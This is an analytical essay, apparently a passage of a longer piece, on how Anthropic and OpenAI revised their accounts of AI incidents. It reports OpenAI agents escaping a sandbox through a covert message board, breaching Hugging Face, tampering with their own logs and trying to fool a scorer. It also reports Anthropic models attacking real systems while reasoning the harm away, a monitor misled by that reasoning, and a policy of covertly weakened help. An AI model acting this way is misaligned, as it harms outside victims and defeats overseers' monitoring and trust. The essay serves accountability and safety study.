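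thezvi found some of this alarming but thought better of Anthropic for publishing it, on the assumption that the company wasn't leaving out the worst. That assumption is difficult to check. Anthropic had given its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and messages, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented or omitted anything. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, described the section it covered as candid on the whole. But it judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports", and it objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the criticisms fair, printed them, and published the report anyway. A Claude model is hardly an independent judge of Anthropic, though in this case it was arguing against the company's interest.

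According to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This is partly why Anthropic supplies much of the evidence about late disclosure. Ranking companies by their known failures would penalize Anthropic for disclosing more and reward a company that had the same gap but never mentioned it.

### The bugs of August 2025

Users are often the first to notice when a model starts giving worse answers, but they have trouble proving it because a language model can answer the same question well one day and badly the next even if nothing has changed. Twice in eight months, Claude users complained of a decline, waited weeks for an explanation, and turned out to be at least partly right.

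The first complaints came in early August 2025. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and published its postmortem of three infrastructure bugs on September 17. One bug, which began on August 5, at first sent 0.8 percent of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to the way Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

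Anthropic introduced the other two bugs on August 25. A faulty server configuration occasionally made Claude produce text that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in reply to an English question. A change to the way Claude picks its next word triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip. As a result, the system sometimes discarded the most likely word.

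Anthropic said it had trouble telling the early complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. This is a believable account of a delay in good faith, and it came with figures for the first bug's reach.

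Anthropic also assured readers in the postmortem that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Many users had suspected it of doing so, and the suspicion returned the following spring.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

By April 2026 some of Claude Code's heaviest users were saying that it ignored instructions, took shortcuts and made more mistakes in long tasks. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described an analysis that appeared to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Laurenzo concluded that between late February and early March Claude had gone from reading widely before it changed code to editing straight away. The analysis drew on 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which Claude opens a file or runs a command.

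Anthropic declined to answer Fortune's specific questions on the record, but Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied to users online. He confirmed that in early March the company had lowered the tool's default "effort", which controls how long Claude reasons before it acts. Users had complained that Claude used too many tokens, the units of text that count toward their usage limits. Cherny said a pop-up had told them about the change. He thought Laurenzo had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden Claude's full reasoning but had not reduced it.

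Nolan (2026) later wrote in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users called this "gaslighting". The replies Fortune attributes to Cherny are milder than that. He admitted one deliberate change and defended it as something users had wanted.

That explanation was incomplete even on the evidence available at the time. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set the effort to its maximum and still found Claude "extremely sloppy", so a lower default can't have caused his problem.

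On April 23 the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributed the decline to three changes.

| Change | In force | Intended? | Effect, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Yes | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests, with much shorter waits |
| Claude's earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | No | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
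| Replies limited to 25 words between tool calls and, usually, 100 at the end | April 16 to April 20 | Yes | A 3 percent drop on one evaluation |

The middle one was a bug in a feature meant to save time and tokens. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it made earlier edits. Anthropic's servers also keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. The copy expires after a period of inactivity, and the servers then have to process everything again. To shorten the conversation in those cases, Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once if a user had been away for more than an hour. Instead, the software kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude worked with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Each deletion also made the cached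 copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their limits early.

Anthropic had good reasons for not finding this quickly. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the company's engineers. It had passed human and automated code reviews. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to one cause, and Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported.

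Small declines are also hard to measure. Suppose Claude completes 80 percent of a set of tasks before a change and 77 percent after it. An engineer would have to run about 7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03², or roughly 2,900 tasks, on each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 level. An individual user can't do that in an afternoon, but a company with Anthropic's resources can. After Anthropic removed the length limit, it promised to run a broad set of tests on every future change to Claude Code's system prompt.

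Anthropic's postmortem gave a less favorable account than Cherny's replies had. In it, the company called a change that he had defended as a response to feedback "the wrong tradeoff" and disclosed a bug that he is not reported to have mentioned. Anthropic made the correction itself, which counts in its favor, but it had fixed the bug on April 10, four days before Fortune's first article and 13 days before the postmortem. Fortune doesn't date Cherny's replies, so he may have written them before anyone found the bug, though whoever declined to answer Fortune's questions might have known more.

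The postmortem also leaves part of the complaint unexplained. Laurenzo's analysis shows the decline starting in late February, but the earliest of Anthropic's three changes dates from March 4. The postmortem doesn't discuss an early February change, which Cherny had mentioned, that let the model decide how much to reason about each task. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* found that Laurenzo's reported symptoms closely match the three causes, but noted that the postmortem does not verify every claim in the analysis.

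Anthropic also didn't say how many users or sessions any of the changes had affected, though it had for the routing bug in September. The only measured loss of quality came from the length limit, which lasted four days. Outside figures don't show how much Claude declined either. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code, but that figure combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 3 percent. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of tasks, compared with 50 and 51 percent for older Claude models. Claude did much worse than OpenAI's models in those tests, but they are little evidence that it had declined.

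Anthropic stated that its API, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude, was unaffected. If so, the fault was in the Claude Code product, and the underlying model was as good as before. Outsiders could test this by sending the same tasks through the API on different dates. None of the critics quoted by Nolan and InfoQ offered such a test, so the claim has been neither confirmed nor contradicted.

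### "We never intentionally degrade our models"

That sentence comes near the top of the April postmortem, just above the list of three changes. The first change was a deliberate decision to make Claude Code reason less by default, and Anthropic's own tests had already shown that this would make it slightly less capable.

Both statements can be read as true. The model stayed the same, and only a setting in the product changed. Claude Code users could raise the effort level again, and Anthropic had put a notice in the product to explain the new default. The company presumably also thought the product was better overall if replies came faster and users reached their usage limits less often. Every such setting trades quality against speed, and a company that picks a middle value isn't necessarily cheating anyone.

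But the people reading the postmortem had complained about a product, and few would have separated the model from its settings. Most users kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Subscribers to the Pro versions of Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, and of the Claude desktop app could not change it at all, according to Nolan's April 14 article. For them the distinction made no practical difference. The September 2025 assurance was easier to defend because it ruled out only specific motives, such as high demand. In April Anthropic ruled out intentional degradation altogether, then described a case that many readers would call intentional degradation.

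Anthropic's motive is still in dispute. The company told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure and that computing power was limited across the industry. It also insisted that the Claude Code problems had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full. Critics suspect that it wanted to save computing power and used "latency", the delay before a reply, as an excuse. Both the lower effort and the deletion of old reasoning would have reduced Anthropic's costs, but the postmortem discusses only the benefits to users. The omission is noticeable, but nobody has produced a document or testimony showing that cost was the real reason. Under the rules of the tally, the suspicion doesn't count as a revision.

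Users have raised further objections since April. InfoQ reported complaints that Claude Code hands tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. The postmortem doesn't address these complaints. InfoQ also described a user who found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn the length limit. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the word limits Anthropic had published, so the company may well have removed the limits and left other requests for brevity in place.

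Anthropic faced a clearer test on June 9, when it released Claude Fable 5. A paragraph in the model's 319-page system card disclosed that it would deliberately give weaker help with some cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that users would not be told their help had been weakened. By contrast, Fable 5 openly passed sensitive requests about biology or cybersecurity to a less powerful model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and defended them as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of use.

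This was intentional degradation on any ordinary reading, and it came less than seven weeks after Anthropic wrote that it never did such a thing. Users therefore could not rely on the April assurance to describe what the company would do next. The April sentence may still have been true when published, since the policy came later and had nothing to do with Claude Code's decline. Anthropic also disclosed the limits on the day of release, though in a place where few customers would look.

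Researchers and developers objected within hours, and some called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the limits visible, and a spokesperson admitted that "we made the wrong tradeoff". The company had said much the same about the lower default in April. Anthropic kept the restrictions, but according to *Anthropic Reverses Course on Hidden AI Restrictions Following Developer Backlash*, API developers would now receive a reason when Fable 5 refused a request, and other users would see that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had answered instead.

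## Stating how large the failure was: OpenAI and Hugging Face

After a company admits a failure, readers still need to know how big it was. OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face is a good test of whether a postmortem tells them. OpenAI published it a day after working out that its own models were responsible, then kept adding to it for five weeks. Outside investigators also read much of the same evidence.

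### From the first note to the break-in

Agents got out of OpenAI's sandbox through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory on May 12 asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By May 26, agents were also using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

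In late June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory during ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can break into a program through a specified weakness. Their traffic made Artifactory unavailable on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaw it had found, and started a rebuilt copy, which also erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

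The next day, agents had a new board, where they wrote messages as folder names. On July 10 one of them found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. From July 11 to 13, agents broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's public service. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it, as Willison (2026) noted. Three days later, agents took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and set off an alert. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20 and made this public on July 21.

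### The accounts side by side

| Subject | OpenAI, July 21 | OpenAI, July 28 | OpenAI, August 26 | METR and Redwood, August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | "A combination of OpenAI models" | No number added | Two models, mainly an internal research model | About 1,200 agents on the message board, some 700 of them in the attack |
| Motive | To obtain test solutions | Unchanged | To cheat on the test | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
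| Isolation | "Highly isolated environment" | No direct internet access | Agents exchanged notes from May 12 and reached the internet by May 26 | Agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in July |
| Other services | None mentioned | Four accounts on four services | Control of a Modal customer's program, and storage in a user's account elsewhere | Agents used the Modal customer's program as a base |
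| Detection | OpenAI's security team found the activity "internally" | Unchanged | Alert on July 19, after signs in May, June and early July | Outside the agreed scope |
| Unnamed model | "Pre-release" | Never intended for release | Never intended for release | Never intended for release, according to OpenAI |

Five of the six rows came to look worse for OpenAI and one came to look better. These are not six independent errors, because OpenAI's silence about the message board accounts for much of the change in both the number of attackers and the isolation of the sandbox.

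### From two models to 1,200 agents

OpenAI's first description of the attackers was accurate. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, and mentioned a more capable one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then stressed to Fortune that the company had mentioned two models without saying there were only two. In August, OpenAI gave the number of models as two.

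But one model can run as thousands of agents at once, and readers of the July post could not tell whether two agents or many had attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, of which about 1,200 used the board. Of the 533 active there as the attack spread, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents assigned work to others, and one issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

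The absence of these figures in July is no sign of bias, because OpenAI could not have produced them by July 21. To get them, the three outside investigators spent six days at its offices and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They had some 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the board, far too much to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. They warn that it made mistakes and that they probably missed some of them.

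OpenAI could have said much earlier that its agents had been working together. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company first did so on August 5, at the Black Hat security conference. Agents in separate experiments had built on one another's work for roughly two months, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI gave this account on stage and released a written version three weeks later.

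OpenAI's account of the damage to Hugging Face expanded less between July and August. On July 21 OpenAI already acknowledged that its models had found a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers and had taken data from its production database. In August it added that the agents had affected 41 servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the whole attack, most of which failed.

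OpenAI said much less at first about the damage to its own systems. In July it wrote that the models had moved through its research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the August report showed that agents had also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. This happened on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Early on July 20, OpenAI's responders were deleting administrator accounts that agents had created, so they knew about at least part of this before the first post.

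OpenAI treats the agents' takeover of its own systems as separate from the Hugging Face attack, which may be why the July post didn't cover it. But the takeover triggered the alert that led OpenAI to Hugging Face, and it showed that the agents were still out of control almost a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

### What the agents were looking for

On July 21 OpenAI wrote that its models had attacked Hugging Face to get "test solutions". METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a program and submit its flag. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking in.

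The agents had also read the paper that describes the benchmark, and concluded from it that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for getting the flags in the wrong way. They spent most of their remaining effort trying to fool this check, and searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include this check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags.

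The evidence for this motive comes from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most had both motives. It rated the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. METR and Redwood didn't have time to check these labels closely and caution that the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's first explanation was therefore more incomplete than false.

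The revision still counts as worse for OpenAI because these agents were trying to make their cheating look legitimate, which is closer to deception than only stealing the answers to a test.

Haste is a good explanation here. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who wrote that the investigators' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on their last visit, when they received much fuller data. If the outside investigators were still changing their minds in August, OpenAI could easily have got the motive wrong in two days.

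OpenAI has less excuse for its August technical report, where it still wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". In a summary post the same day, OpenAI also called this a primary driver, but added that most agents already had the correct flag and were reasoning about the scorer. Someone who read only the longer report would have missed that qualification.

Neither July account mentioned that agents had tampered with records of their own actions. METR and Redwood found that at least 20 percent of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in doing so, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained successful alterations. All the alterations they found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, hardly ever about fooling people. The investigators could not rule out subtler tampering they had missed.

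OpenAI gave a milder account of the tampering. It wrote in August that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. But METR and Redwood found altered output in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs, or if OpenAI was describing other runs. OpenAI did not explain the difference, and the investigators had not seen its report before publication.

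### A "highly isolated environment"

OpenAI used this phrase in the same post that described its models getting out, so the phrase can't have meant that the sandbox had held. But it gave the impression that the sandbox was a strong barrier, and that unusually capable models had broken it by finding an unknown flaw. The July 28 update reinforced this impression by specifying that the models had no direct internet access and had exploited a previously unknown weakness in Artifactory.

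The later record shows that the barrier had been failing for two months. Agents built the first message board with shared Artifactory credentials that OpenAI had given them, so they didn't need to exploit any flaw. They reached the internet more than six weeks before the attack. On May 26, some agents wrote to Hugging Face using other people's exposed credentials, though OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July break-in.

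The July accounts also covered only isolation from the internet. OpenAI had meant to isolate most of its agents from one another too, and this second barrier mattered at least as much. The agents shared what they found, so a flaw that one agent discovered became available to hundreds.

OpenAI thought it had solved the problem in early July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It had blocked the flaw that agents had used to gain administrator control, but within about a day of the restart, agents found other ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. The research model was partly trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI believes this probably made the idea of a second board more obvious to it.

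Even in August, a heading in OpenAI's technical report stated that tests like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment". Under that heading, the report describes how OpenAI had designed the sandbox, then explains over the next pages how agents defeated it.

### Other companies' systems

In the first post, Hugging Face was the only outside victim. A week later OpenAI disclosed that models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It said the models had done no more than read data in two of the accounts, and had used the other two for storage and as a relay. The same day, Reuters reported that agents had accessed systems at Modal, a cloud computing company.

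The August report describes a more serious breach in the Modal case. A Modal customer was running a program that anyone could reach without logging in. An agent exploited the program, gained full control of the customer's workspace, and launched the attack on Hugging Face from there. If this is the relay from the July 28 update, OpenAI understated what happened when it first described it as the use of an exposed credential.

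Hugging Face had to amend its report to make clear that Modal's own infrastructure was unharmed. Victims' accounts can therefore need correcting too, and this correction made the failure look smaller.

Another case came to light on September 7. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked the site earlier in the year and used it as a message board. OpenAI had kept quiet about this for weeks and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, so it may have known when it published its August reports. The wiki was a separate incident and doesn't make those reports false, and it might be consistent with OpenAI's July statement that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. But anyone relying on the August reports would have thought that the agents' message boards were all on OpenAI's own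 network.

### Who noticed, and when

"OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally," the company wrote on July 21. The sentence directly followed a description of models running code on Hugging Face's servers. Most readers would have concluded that OpenAI had caught its models attacking Hugging Face.

OpenAI's technical report gives a different sequence. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The July 19 alert concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI, and at first nobody there linked it to Hugging Face. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.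 The two companies did not realize until then that they were probably investigating the same incident.

The July sentence is literally true of what OpenAI's security team found on July 19. OpenAI opened the post by crediting Hugging Face with detecting and containing the attack, and later noted that Hugging Face had begun its response before the two teams connected, so a careful reader could work out that Hugging Face had noticed first. But OpenAI didn't say when it made its own discovery, and the date would have shown that its alert came three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. On July 29, Fortune was still asking when OpenAI had realized that its models were responsible. Reuters had already reported that it was after July 16, and OpenAI published the dates itself four weeks after that report.

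OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said what the team did about it. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders investigating the outage found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory.

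OpenAI wrote in August that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but on June 27, two weeks before the breach, a less advanced tool alerted staff, who understood what the agents were doing and let them continue. Better detection alone might therefore not have prevented the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged this weakness and promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate or stop a run. It wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary post published the same day that they "should have".

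### What was known inside OpenAI on July 21

The May and June warnings show that some employees knew things that OpenAI left out of its first post, but not that whoever wrote the post knew them. The table separates what some employees knew from what the writer of the post knew.

| Left out on July 21 | First known inside OpenAI | Known to the July investigators by July 21? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used a message board | Late May, by one team | Very likely |
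| Agents reached the internet in May | Late May, by the same team | No public evidence |
| Staff let a run continue after an alert | June 27, by on-call staff | No public evidence |
| Agents had taken over Artifactory before the outage | July 5, by responders | Very likely |
| OpenAI's alert came after Hugging Face's disclosure | July 19 | Yes |

The people who wrote the post may plausibly not have known about the late-May sighting and the June 27 alert. OpenAI says that on July 5 the leaders in charge of its incident response were unaware of the message board, even though colleagues had seen it twice. If the information hadn't reached those leaders in six weeks, it may not have reached the post's writers two weeks later. Such poor communication is a serious failing in a company that tests dangerous capabilities, but it isn't evidence that the postmortem was slanted.

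It is harder to believe that the authors didn't know about the earlier takeover of Artifactory. Responders had investigated it as a security incident, and on July 6 OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. So when OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated", its security staff had known for two weeks that agents had taken control of the only service connecting the sandbox to the outside.

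OpenAI's investigators also appear to have known about the message board. On July 20, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for it. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had also copied the board's contents that day. The responders may not have immediately understood what they had found, and nobody could have read that many messages overnight.

This excuse gets weaker with time. By July 24 Greenblatt had publicly asked whether the two models had colluded, as Forlini reported. On July 29 OpenAI agreed that METR and Redwood would examine, among other things, how far the agents had collaborated. Yet OpenAI mentioned neither the board nor any collaboration in its updates of July 28 and 29. It may have wanted to finish checking the facts first, but disclosing that agents had exchanged messages would not have required revealing a security flaw.

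The clearest omission is the date of the July 19 alert, because that alert started the investigation the post described. OpenAI didn't need more time to find the date. Nothing public shows why it is missing, and an author concentrating on the attack itself might not have thought it important. But the omission made OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was.

### In OpenAI's defense

OpenAI named itself as the source of the attack within a day of discovering the link, before the public knew whose model was responsible. Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server, so the company might not have stayed anonymous for long, but many companies would still have waited for legal review to finish.

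OpenAI didn't play down the event either. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the company called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident". Readers of the first post would have been alarmed, even if they underestimated how many agents were involved and how long the problem had lasted.

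OpenAI also labeled its findings preliminary and promised a fuller report. It dated its updates, so readers can distinguish them from the original text. But the preliminary label applied only to the findings in general, and OpenAI stated without qualification that the environment was highly isolated and that its own team had found the activity. It also wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were focused on solving the test. The two July updates did not correct any of these statements.

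Most of the damaging revisions came from OpenAI or from records it gave to outsiders. METR and Redwood had agreed to leave the events of May and OpenAI's handling of the incident out of their investigation, so the public learned of the late-May sighting and the June 27 decision from OpenAI. A company determined to protect its image could have omitted both, and outsiders would have had great difficulty finding out.

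One revision made OpenAI look better. On July 21 the company described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be using it. A week later OpenAI said the model was an internal research prototype that was never intended for release and had since been deactivated. The first wording had made the danger to the public sound greater than it was, which is the opposite of what we would expect from reassurance bias.

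The July 28 update also said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This was still true in August, but by then OpenAI had disclosed that the model that regained administrator access to Artifactory on July 19 came from the same family as Astra, its next major release. OpenAI stressed that this was a distinct model with different post-training and that it, too, was not meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already been released, did take part in the attack on Hugging Face, though with fewer safeguards than the public version.

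### What the final report left out

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's technical report did not include the prompt its researchers had given the agents. The exact wording would help outsiders judge how far the agents had departed from their instructions. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's question about the prompt. METR and Redwood provided some of the missing detail, reporting that the instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail.

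Forlini also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's, which contained code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report had no code excerpts and left out the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. It quoted one short note from May 12 and gave an invented example of another message. This criticism applies only to the technical report, since OpenAI quoted several real messages and pieces of reasoning in its summary post.

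OpenAI's report traces the agents' actions to the minute, but its largest gap is that it doesn't explain why the team that saw the message board in May failed to raise an alarm, or why on-call staff thought the June run could safely continue. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The answers may come from elsewhere, because Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week the report came out, and other states have asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

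## Naming the cause: the model or the test setup

The later record mostly changed the reported size of OpenAI's failure, but it changed the reported cause of Anthropic's. On July 30, Anthropic blamed the way it had set up its cybersecurity tests. Six weeks later, it blamed the models too and took back what it had written about their beliefs.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating harmful actions by AI models, classifies a harmful act as misalignment if the AI system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realize it was doing harm. A simple filter on destructive actions should be enough to stop a confused model, but not one that intends to get around the filter.

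### The July diagnosis

In each of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, a Claude model was working on one of Irregular's capture-the-flag exercises, and its prompt wrongly stated that it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack an invented company. In four runs it made no progress, found a real company with the same name online, and broke into that company's systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others, and compromised one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

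Anthropic based its diagnosis on the transcripts, including the models' chains of thought. Mythos 5 and the research model had kept describing the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic accepted these descriptions as sincere. It wrote that Claude "believed" the package registry was part of the simulation, and that the models had "arguably reasonably" come to this belief because of the false statement in the prompt. On this reading, the models had done what the exercise asked, and whoever left the connection open was mainly at fault. Journalists repeated the claim. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

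But the July post also contained evidence against its own diagnosis. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that the company was real and carried on, so a false belief that it was in a simulation can't explain its behavior. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then dismissed this concern because it didn't recognize the certificates securing its connections and because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Anthropic admitted that a human in the same position would probably have realized the package was real, and that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. The post therefore gave readers most of the awkward facts but drew a milder conclusion than those facts supported.

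### What a model's reasoning is evidence of

In *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of the summer's incidents, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) separate evidence that an agent acted from evidence of why it acted. When they write that a model "believed" something, they mean only that the model's written reasoning stated it.

By that standard, Anthropic made three claims in July and had good evidence for only the first. The first is that Mythos 5's reasoning called the registry simulated, which anyone can see in the transcript. The second is that Mythos 5 believed this, which is less certain because models don't always write down what drives them. The third is that it attacked because of this belief. Supporting that claim requires showing that Mythos 5 would have behaved differently without the belief, which a closer reading of the transcript can't do.

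Anthropic later found that its monitoring system made the same error. In this system, one Claude model reviews another's transcripts for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. When Anthropic ran it on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When the monitor saw only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. People who rely on a chain of thought to diagnose a failure can be misled in the same way.

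### Rerunning the transcripts

On August 31 Anthropic changed its diagnosis to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It hedged the claim of motivated reasoning, writing that the models "may have" interpreted evidence to keep their original belief. It also listed open questions, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the targets were real.

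Anthropic published its full reassessment nine days later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Using three methods in addition to the one it used in July, Anthropic found "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements.

| Method | What the researchers do | What it can show | Main weakness |
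|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Read what the model wrote between actions | The reasons the model gave | The model may leave out what drives it |
| Follow-up questions | Stop the transcript at some point and ask the model about its situation | Whether its answers fit its earlier reasoning and each other | Answers vary with the wording of the question |
| Resampling | Edit the evidence at some point and run the model again from there | Whether that evidence changes what the model does | Edits may look unnatural, and earlier misbehavior stays in the transcript |
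| Analysis of activations | Translate the numbers inside the model into words | Whether its internal state fits its text | The translation tools can make things up |

Resampling is the only one of the four methods that directly tests what causes an action. A language model's output is partly random, so researchers can run the model many times from the same point and count how often it attacks, then change one line of the evidence and count again.

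Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet. It showed fresh copies of the model the results from the incident one at a time, without the preceding conversation. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment in three of its actions, about 1 percent, and had called the results part of a simulation in 72 percent.

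Then the researchers made the evidence more realistic at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. This result is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis, because if the belief in a simulation had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer.

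The belief did matter, though. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. It apparently attacked unless it was certain of this.

When asked follow-up questions shortly after it settled on its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible effects on real systems in about 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, the figure was close to zero, even though the evidence had only become stronger. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, and 13 percent of the time otherwise. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of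 the time and stopped or scaled back 7 percent of the time.

The analysis of activations added little. In 44 of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, there was an internal signal that one of the tools translated as "this is real". Other signals suggested that the model was building a justification for continuing, but a model writing an argument for continuing would produce them anyway. Anthropic calls this evidence weak, and found nothing to show that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was dishonest. The essay's definitions of "mistake" and "misalignment" don't quite fit a model that could recognize evidence that the environment was real but explained it away.

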